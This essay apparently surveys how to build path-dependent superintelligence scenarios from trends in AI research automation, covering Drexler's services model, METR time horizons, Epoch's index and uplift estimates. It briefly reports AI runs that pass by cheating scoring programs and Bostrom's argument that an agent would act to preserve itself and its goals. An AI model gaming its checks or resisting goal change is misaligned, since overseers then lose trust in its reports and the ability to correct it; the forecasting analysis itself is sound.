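# Building path-dependent scenarios for superintelligence from current trends

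## Drexler's proposal and the terms it needs

A scenario for superintelligence describes a sequence of events through which AI could come to perform far beyond the best people. People who work on AI safety and policy write such scenarios to think through which dangers might come first and what defences would exist by then. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that scenarios should start from two trends already visible in the AI of the time. Developers were automating more and more of AI research, and AI systems were providing a widening range of services. At the end of the introduction, Drexler advises forecasters to use the two trends as an anchor, and to picture any sudden break from them as happening in the world that the trends will have produced by then.

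An anchor ties a projection to a measurement. For example, a parent guessing how tall a child will be at twelve can anchor the guess to the pencil marks on the door frame or rely on a general idea of how tall twelve-year-olds are. A growth spurt could still make the anchored guess wrong, but the marks rule out many heights, and the parent can use next year's mark to check the guess.

The second half of the advice concerns surprises, such as a laboratory discovering a method of machine learning far better than any before it. The effects of such a discovery depend on the state of the world at the time. If AI systems already do expert work in computer security and research, the laboratory's rivals and the people responsible for defence have those systems too, and the discovery gives a smaller advantage than it would have given ten years earlier. Drexler thought that dangerous self-modifying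 AI, if anyone built it, would probably appear in "a world already in possession of general superintelligent-level capabilities". But he granted that advanced services would also make a dangerous system easier to build, and a breakthrough may come before the defensive services work well.

### Basic terms

"Superintelligent-level capabilities" means performance well beyond the best humans across a wide range of tasks, whether by one system or by many together. Counting many systems together departs from older usage. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Drexler would count a coordinated pool of systems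 if together they could do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and develop the next generation of AI. Forecasters using different definitions could agree on every fact about such a pool and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived.

An AI service is a task that an AI system performs for a user or another system. The term describes what the system does, regardless of how it was built. Drexler's standard example is translation, which turns text in one language into text in another. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry or history and still only translate.

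Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is Drexler's model of general intelligence as an expanding set of AI services that includes the service of developing new ones. A rough comparison is a large hospital, where no member of staff can treat every illness, but the hospital as a whole comes close and can train people to give new treatments. "Comprehensive" describes a direction more than a finished state. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares the later report's title, Drexler (2018) compared the word to "infinite". Drexler also admitted to abusing the related word "asymptotic", using it to mean growth in scope and skill towards an arbitrary limit. CAIS is also partly a recommendation, since Drexler thought that developers who kept to the services pattern would avoid some of the worst risks. Forecasters who use the model therefore need to separate its description of AI development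 from this advice.

An anchor trend is a series of past and present measurements that a forecast starts from. A trend break is a lasting change in the trend's rate, or a jump in its level, that the earlier data gave no reason to expect. For example, if a household's electricity use has been growing by 2% a year, buying an electric car causes a trend break. Even a large increase during one cold January is not a break, because it is temporary.

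A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on its starting conditions. For example, if a town builds its railway before its suburbs, the suburbs grow along the line. If the suburbs come first, the railway has to go around or under them. Two towns that began with the same land and money can therefore differ for a century.

### The self-rewriting machine

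Drexler's proposal was a reply to an older way of thinking about advanced AI, which the statistician I. J. Good put in its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) reproduces the passage in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The first would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

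Good wrote of machines designing other machines. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) more clearly describes one machine rewriting itself. A "seed AI" creates a smarter version of itself, which does the same, each cycle faster than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Bostrom offered this as one type of scenario and also allowed for a more gradual transition with several centres of power.

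Nobody could examine such a machine, so people reasoned about it from an abstract model. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined an agent with some final goal and great skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argued that, whatever its goal, the agent would usually have reason to stay in existence and keep that goal unchanged, because both make success more likely. This method needs almost no facts about how real AI works, which made it useful when few facts were available. In the 2018 talk, Drexler explained that people did not know what advanced AI would look like, so they abstracted from the intelligent systems they did know, which were humans. He argued that by then people could also look at where AI systems came from (research and development) and what they did (tasks).

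Bostrom had warned at length against imagining AI with human motives. Drexler objected that the warning did not go far enough. Even without human values and limits, the rational-agent model still includes a central mind that makes decisions, which a translation system or a chip-design tool does not need.

Drexler also argued that AI services would come before a self-modifying agent. A machine able to rewrite itself into something much smarter would need great skill at developing AI. Before building it, its makers would have weaker systems with some of that skill, and they would use those systems for ordinary research, where the tasks are loosely connected and none requires competence at everything. Confining the skill to a single self-modifying agent would be harder and bring no extra benefit. On this view, the agent is "a potential branch" from a path that AI development is already following.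 The technical half of the argument is stronger than the half about motives. Drexler conceded that many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning an agent with broad abilities of its own, and would probably succeed unless somebody stopped them. Evidence is needed to determine whether developers have followed the expected order since 2019.

### The three-step argument

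Drexler's case for expecting AI to take over AI research has the same logical form as Good's:

1. Advances in AI will, by hypothesis, make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

Good applied the general claim to a machine that already outperformed everyone at everything, while Drexler applied it to a technology that improves one task at a time. In Drexler's version, the feedback starts much earlier, with the first tool that saves an AI researcher an afternoon of work.

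The examples available in 2017 were narrow. Jaderberg and colleagues had automated the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a neural network trains. Bello and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to find better versions of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network as it learns. Zoph and colleagues used the same technique to discover better network designs. Engineers had previously done much of this work manually, relying on intuition. Drexler recalled in the talk that a senior person at DeepMind had said one such task would require human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?", and DeepMind then produced a paper in which software beat people at choosing hyperparameters. People still had to define the options the software searched, and Drexler expected both this and fundamental innovations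 to depend on human insight for some time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from OpenAI's figures that by November 2026 AI agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, though OpenAI still called humans central to AI development.

The argument is valid, because whatever is true of all human tasks is true of the tasks that make up AI research. Its soundness therefore depends on the first premise, which Drexler assumed for readers who "take advanced AI seriously". A sceptic who thinks some human work will always resist automation can reject that premise, and may well name research judgement as the exception, which is the point in dispute. The argument works better against someone who expects AI to surpass people at everything but imagines human researchers doing all the work until a self-improving machine appears, because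 those two beliefs contradict each other.

None of the three steps specifies how fast AI takes over research tasks. They would hold whether it took over one a month or one a decade. In a later AI Prospects essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler called the full automation of research tasks a question of "timelines, not outcomes". That description is fair if one grants the premise, because the argument then establishes that full automation will happen but not when.

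How much partial automation would speed up research is also uncertain. A ten-week research project might involve six weeks of programming and four of deciding what to try and judging the results. Software that reduced the programming time to zero would make the project two and a half times as fast, but better programming tools could not speed it up further. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, raise the same concern about science in general, that faster work on some tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Drexler agreed in the later essay that easing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, but added that removing all of them would bring a revolution. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic about the loop as a whole. It predicts that friction and repetition will grow as developers add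 computing power and agents, so that progress looks closer to a straight line than to an explosion.

Automated AI research is also not sufficient for superintelligent-level capabilities, as Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Faster AI research does not by itself supply the results of drug trials, for instance, which a system might need to outdo the best medical researchers. Drexler could answer that the first premise covers medicine along with everything else. But then the conclusion would rest on that premise, and automating AI research would add only speed, which the argument does not measure.

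Drexler's model assumes nothing about how fast automation proceeds or the order in which particular research tasks are automated. Drexler counted this as a strength, and it is one for a general claim about where AI is heading. But a path-dependent scenario consists largely of that pace and order, so its writer has to get them from somewhere else.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Measured trends can supply the pace, and forecasters usually express it as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at x₀ and its doubling time T stays constant, then after a time t it has reached

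x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, or roughly a thousand. Small differences in T therefore matter a great deal after a few years.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 15 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 10 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 5 years 10 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 3 years 4 months |

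Bostrom's 1998 paper contains an early anchored projection of this kind. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and a low estimate of the power needed to simulate a human brain was 100 trillion. The gap is a factor of 67, or slightly more than six doublings. That takes about six years if computing power doubles every 12 months and nine if it doubles every 18, so Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008. The right rate was unclear because the doubling time for chips had drifted from one year to two and back again. Bostrom was willing to rely on the trend for about fifteen years. Beyond that, a forecaster would have to ask what was physically feasible and accept a wider range of dates.

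A logarithmic chart makes steady growth easy to recognise. On an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal factors, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. A quantity that doubles every year therefore climbs by the same distance every year, and its points lie on a straight line. The algebra gives the same result. Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides of the formula turns the multiplication into an addition:

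log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

This is the equation of a straight line whose slope is 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Two data points are enough to calculate a doubling time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an AI model from early 2025 could complete software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and a model from a year later could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. That is an eightfold rise, or three doublings in twelve months, so the doubling time was four months. In the earlier trend it was seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on data from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives yearly growth instead. It puts the older rate at about 3 times a year and the newer one at about 10 times, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the four months calculated from Anthropic's figures.

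Both kinds of trend break are recognisable on a logarithmic chart. A change in growth rate bends the line, as when the doubling time shortens from seven months to four. A one-off jump in level shifts the line up without changing its slope. Both are harder to see on a linear chart, because even steady doubling looks flat for years and then seems to shoot upwards, at a point that depends on the scale of the axis.

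This treatment doesn't suit every series. A share cannot exceed 100%, so once AI systems do more than half of AI research work, their share cannot double again. The first of Drexler's two trends, measured as a share, must therefore level off even if the research itself is still getting faster.

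## Measuring what AI systems can do over time

Most tests of AI have a ceiling too. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and once an AI system gets nearly all of them right, its score can hardly rise however much the system improves. To follow progress from 2019 to 2026, a forecaster would have to combine many benchmarks, each useful for a short time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed avoiding this problem by measuring how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a system can complete. This quantity, the time horizon, has no upper limit and can keep doubling.

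The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long the system works on it. AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. METR wants tasks that are harder to split up, such as debugging a complicated program in which each repair exposes the next fault.

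### How METR calculates a horizon

METR begins by timing people on a suite of tasks. Until November 2026 the suite held 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, working as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is two hours if one person took one hour and another took four. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.

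Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR's staff look for runs in which it passed by cheating the scoring program. The results give a success rate for short tasks, longer tasks and so on. METR fits a logistic curve through them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

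Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The number α is larger for more capable systems, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At an 80% chance the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by 1.39/β doublings.

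Take an imaginary system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five, so its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives the rest of its record:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

On this curve, the system reaches a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

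The 80% figure depends heavily on β. With a β of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same 16-hour system would have an 80% horizon of less than an hour and a half. Kwa explained in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that, because two numbers determine the whole curve, a system that improves at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at anything. In a later METR note (2026), Alexander Barry guessed that the published 80% horizons should rise by about 20%, and could not rule out 50%. Jonas Moss put the error at a factor of ten in the title of *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Forecasters who care about reliable automation will want the 80% series, but they should allow a much wider margin of error than for the 50% series.

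The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the remaining third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset, where repeated runs of one system on one task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If each run had been an independent draw from the fitted curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Running an agent again therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, since many of its failures are on tasks it cannot do at all.

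### Running out of long tasks

A curve is reliable only if there are enough tasks near the point where it crosses 50%, and METR has repeatedly had too few. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered for that year's leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a published horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, because its failure on every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve.

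In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even with the larger suite, METR's early March estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Small decisions in the analysis had also begun to affect the results. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March note for METR (2026), Barry reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% while changing older ones less. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the suite could not reliably measure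 horizons above 16 hours.

METR published a new version of its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks far longer than any in the old suite and others that were more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The earlier chart had shown horizons doubling about every four months, or every 3.6 months by the growth rate in *METR Time Horizons*. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, though, so the human times on which the chart is based depend more on expert opinion and less on direct timing at this end of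 the scale.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a job its own researchers do, and the staff who scored the designs judged none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One explanation is that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check each answer immediately, as it can with code and mathematics. It takes longer to check whether a research direction was a good choice.

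AI research includes both checkable tasks and tasks that are hard to check, so the doubling time for checkable tasks is an uncertain guide to the automation of AI research as a whole. The hard-to-check tasks have no doubling time of their own. A grade that rises from below a threshold to just above it shows improvement, but not how fast the improvement is happening, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

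### One score from many benchmarks

Forecasters can also keep the existing benchmarks and combine them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this, placing models on a single scale built from many tests. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Its index, like METR's curve, belongs to item response theory, a branch of statistics familiar from school examinations that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In its simplest form the theory assumes that

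ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Suppose system A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and system B scores 88%. The log-odds of those scores are 0 and 2, so B is two points more able than A. On a hard benchmark, B scores 12% and system C scores 50%, which puts C two points above B. C must then be four points above A, even if A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. With hundreds of scores, the estimates won't agree perfectly, so a computer calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

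Chaining tests together in this way lets the index cover a long period and draw on many tests. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the units on Epoch's scale have no meaning of their own, because Epoch does not tie ability to anything outside the tests, as METR does with human working time. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so it would be meaningless to say that a model's score had doubled.

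The more serious objection is that equal gains in a benchmark score may not represent equal gains in ability. The Mohs scale has this problem. It ranks minerals by which one scratches which, with talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The order is right, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is larger than the difference between corundum and talc. Similarly, going from 90% to 95% on school algebra may change nothing outside the test, while going from never finding a new drug to finding one in a hundred attempts could change medicine. If a benchmark only ranks models, it can show which is better but not whether progress is speeding up, because that requires comparing the sizes of the steps.

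Equal steps on the index have a constant statistical meaning, because in the simple formula every extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. But this applies to test questions, and a forecast usually concerns what people could do with the system. Epoch AI used the index as one of four measures and found that progress sped up around 2024, but it cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

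### How firm are the hours?

Tasks can be measured by how long they take people, but equal steps in human time could be unequal steps in difficulty for a machine. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with length from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They found a relationship close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly harder for an AI system than one that takes three minutes.

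This means that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one required far less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on a logarithmic chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. It did better than METR's method on all twelve accuracy measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was within the margin of error.

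The correction matters most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. It barely changes the latest values, because the old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest systems. It has more effect on the past trend that forecasters extend, because several doublings in the middle of the chart represented small gains. The correction also removes a reason for confidence about the future, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks. If difficulty levels off again there, horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement, and if it climbs steeply, they would rise slowly even with large improvements.

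Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on software tasks, even though its axis is in hours. If so, forecasters can rely more on the shape of its trend than on the specific hour values.

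An independent check of the human timings points the same way. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it often depends on a few people or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

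- An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.
- Taking account of failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successes, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

The contrast arises because a doubling time is calculated from the ratio between horizons. If every task really takes humans 2.3 times as long as recorded, horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours become 2.3, 9.2 and 36.8 hours, each still four times the one before. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves up but keeps the same slope. A forecast of when horizons will reach a given length moves earlier by 1.2 doubling times, or a little over four months at the recent pace.

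The error would change the slope of the line only if it grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder, longer tasks, which the public data cannot test. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too low relative to those for short ones, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Neither check can show how different tasks would change the chart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, warns against treating horizons as universal properties of a model, since they depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks. In that study, a different formula for how success declines with task length produced similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice of tasks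 matters more than the choice of formula. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) expected horizons on all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, and found that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI research is the work that matters most for Drexler's first trend. By late 2026, two of the companies doing it had published figures on how often their own agents succeed. OpenAI's appeared in reports on its research and Google's in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with what the benchmarks imply. METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam used estimates of METR's hours based on each model's score on Epoch's index.

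At 80% success, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The gap was larger for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its projections were 111 and 114 times too long, respectively. Naam also found that the leading models' converted horizon on 1 September 2026, 26.7 hours, was 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

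According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said in a post of 18 November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier report of OpenAI's internal results, in which success rates generally rose during 2026 across several categories of difficulty, while researchers gave their agents longer and more complex work.

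That last detail complicates comparisons over time, because employees hand over harder jobs as the tools get better, while a benchmark's tasks stay fixed. Sorting jobs by length helps only partly, since a two-hour job that someone delegates in October may be messier than one they delegated in June. Success rates at work can therefore rise slowly even while the systems improve quickly.

METR and OpenAI may also measure the length of a task differently. METR times people who have little or no background in a task, as a new freelancer would, and says that its figures probably exceed the time an expert would need in ordinary work. An OpenAI engineer who knows the code might take 15 minutes to make a repair that takes a newcomer two hours. If OpenAI bases task length on how long its own staff take, this difference accounts for part of the thirtyfold gap. But forecasters want to know how much of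 the engineers' work AI can take over, so the engineers' shorter times are the relevant ones for them.

Naam lists three objections that critics raised.

**Epoch's index might not be the ideal measure.** Converting it into hours adds error, especially for models beyond the range that METR has measured, but the error would have to be very large to explain the gap at OpenAI. If the conversion overstated the hours by a factor of 2.3, the size of the shift that ErnestScribbler found for the human times, the gap would still be fourteenfold. OpenAI also found, without using the index, that its models were weaker on employees' tasks than on METR's.

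**Anthropic might be far ahead.** This could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the best model from any company. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, for which Naam compared each company's internal results with the benchmark estimate for the same model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's agents do better on Anthropic's own work. Naam complains that the company has released less detailed data than OpenAI, and it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

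**Some of the tasks might be impossible.** METR designs its tasks so that a capable person can finish them, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, because the request is unclear or the idea behind it doesn't work. Even a few such requests greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a company uses the imaginary system with the 16-hour horizon, and 18% of its requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the system must succeed on almost 98% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 3.2 hours to less than 14 minutes. If 20% of requests are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

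The 50% horizon falls much less, from 16 hours to between 9 and 10, so it can be used to test the objection. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests an internal 50% horizon of two or three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early in the year, was already about 12 hours. Impossible requests could therefore explain much of the gap that Naam found at 80%, but a severalfold gap at 50% needs another cause. The obvious candidates are messier work and the engineers' better knowledge of their own code.

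For a forecast, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If the ratio stays at 33, the delay is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the recent pace, so a forecaster could keep METR's trend and add 18 months to every date. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the horizon on real work takes longer to double than the benchmark horizon, and the delay grows every year. Four months of data from a changing mix of tasks are not enough to settle whether the gap is widening. There is much stronger evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do at work.

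### What makes a good anchor

An anchor trend needs a unit that means something outside the test. The time a task takes a person is such a unit when it predicts how hard the task is for an AI system. It predicts difficulty for METR's software tasks as a whole, but less well for those that take between 2 and 30 minutes. For questions about videos, METR found little connection between human time and AI success. An hour-long video takes an hour to watch, but the answer to a question about it may lie in a single scene. Nguyen and Fithian add that equal steps in the unit should correspond to equal steps in difficulty, or the forecaster should at least know where they do not.

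The series also needs tasks well beyond what current systems can do. METR's old suite contained tasks of up to about 30 hours, so a system with a 16-hour horizon was less than one doubling, or about three months, from the suite's upper limit. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite meant to last another two years would need tasks about a hundred times as long as that system's horizon, or some 1,600 hours each. Timing four people on one such task would take more than three person-years of paid work. Estimates are therefore replacing measured times for the longest tasks, and an index such as Epoch's, which needs no human times, becomes more attractive as systems improve.

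Finally, the forecaster has to know how the series relates to real work. In March 2026, METR examined this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems repair faults in real software projects and automatic tests check the repairs. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. This result gives forecasters a rough way to convert benchmark scores into useful work, but only for one date. To use it in a projection, they would need to see whether the relationship holds when the comparison is repeated every few months on the same kinds of task. OpenAI and Google could supply these repeated comparisons from their internal data if they kept the task categories fixed and published how they judge a task's length.

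## Measuring the automation of AI research and the spread of AI services

To follow Drexler's two trends, a forecaster needs to know what work people hand over to AI systems and how much faster it goes as a result. Benchmark scores are not enough, because a laboratory could have agents that pass every benchmark and still do its research much as before if its staff did not trust them with real work. For research, the speedup is usually measured as uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up a person's or an organisation's work. With an uplift of 2, a team does in one week what would otherwise take two.

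### From one task to a whole laboratory

Estimates of uplift since 2025 range from less than 1x to about 12x. They differ so much partly because they measure different things: a single programming task, everything a researcher does in a week, or the rate at which a company's models improve. Uplift is usually smaller for a whole company than for a single task, because the faster work has to wait for slower work.

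Suppose AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster and leaves the other 20% alone. If the job used to take 100 hours, the first part now takes 8 hours and the second still takes 20. The total is 28 hours, so the whole job runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the first part took no time at all, the 20 hours would remain, so the job could never run more than five times faster. For a share s of the work that runs g times faster, the formula is

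speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Once a tool makes part of the work much faster, improving it further adds little to the overall speed-up. In the example, raising g from 10 to 100 increases the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, whereas extending the original tenfold gain to 90% of the work increases it to 5.3.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. A researcher who can run ten quick experiments may not need to think as long about which one to run, in which case the gain can exceed Amdahl's limit.

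Computing power is a further bottleneck for a laboratory, because experiments need it as well as people. In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) cited a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk. It estimates how much a laboratory's research speeds up by multiplying the speed-up of the researchers, raised to the power 0.55, by the increase in computing power, raised to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, and a twelvefold speed-up would less than quadruple it.

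### Trials and surveys

The best evidence about single tasks comes from randomised trials. METR's 2025 trial randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 real tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. Dubach recounts that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools they used are long out of date, so the 19% figure is too. Their misjudgement is still relevant because many later estimates of uplift rely on people's beliefs about their own speed.

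METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and estimated in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast (METR, 2026). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and between 5% and 25% depending on the context.

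The true effect was probably larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to do it without AI. Others ran several agents on different tasks at once, so the time from start to finish of one task no longer measured how much of the developer's time it took. Such trials need people willing to work without the tool, and they become harder to find as the tool improves.

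Surveys avoid this problem and are easy to repeat. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output fourfold. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, such a number, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic was equally willing to keep its AI tools or swap them for technical staff who each did four hours of work in every hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, which came out just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a few months later.

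In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. By October, Anthropic employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

Bias in people's claims about their uplift distorts the trend mainly if the bias changes over time, as it probably does. If people always claimed twice their true uplift, the claims would still double whenever the uplift doubled. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people may overrate a new tool because it is novel and later underrate it as their expectations rise. Staff may also stop counting a fully automated task as part of their job, in which case the survey would miss the largest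 gains.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has also published a measure that does not depend on opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much finished code into the shared project per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

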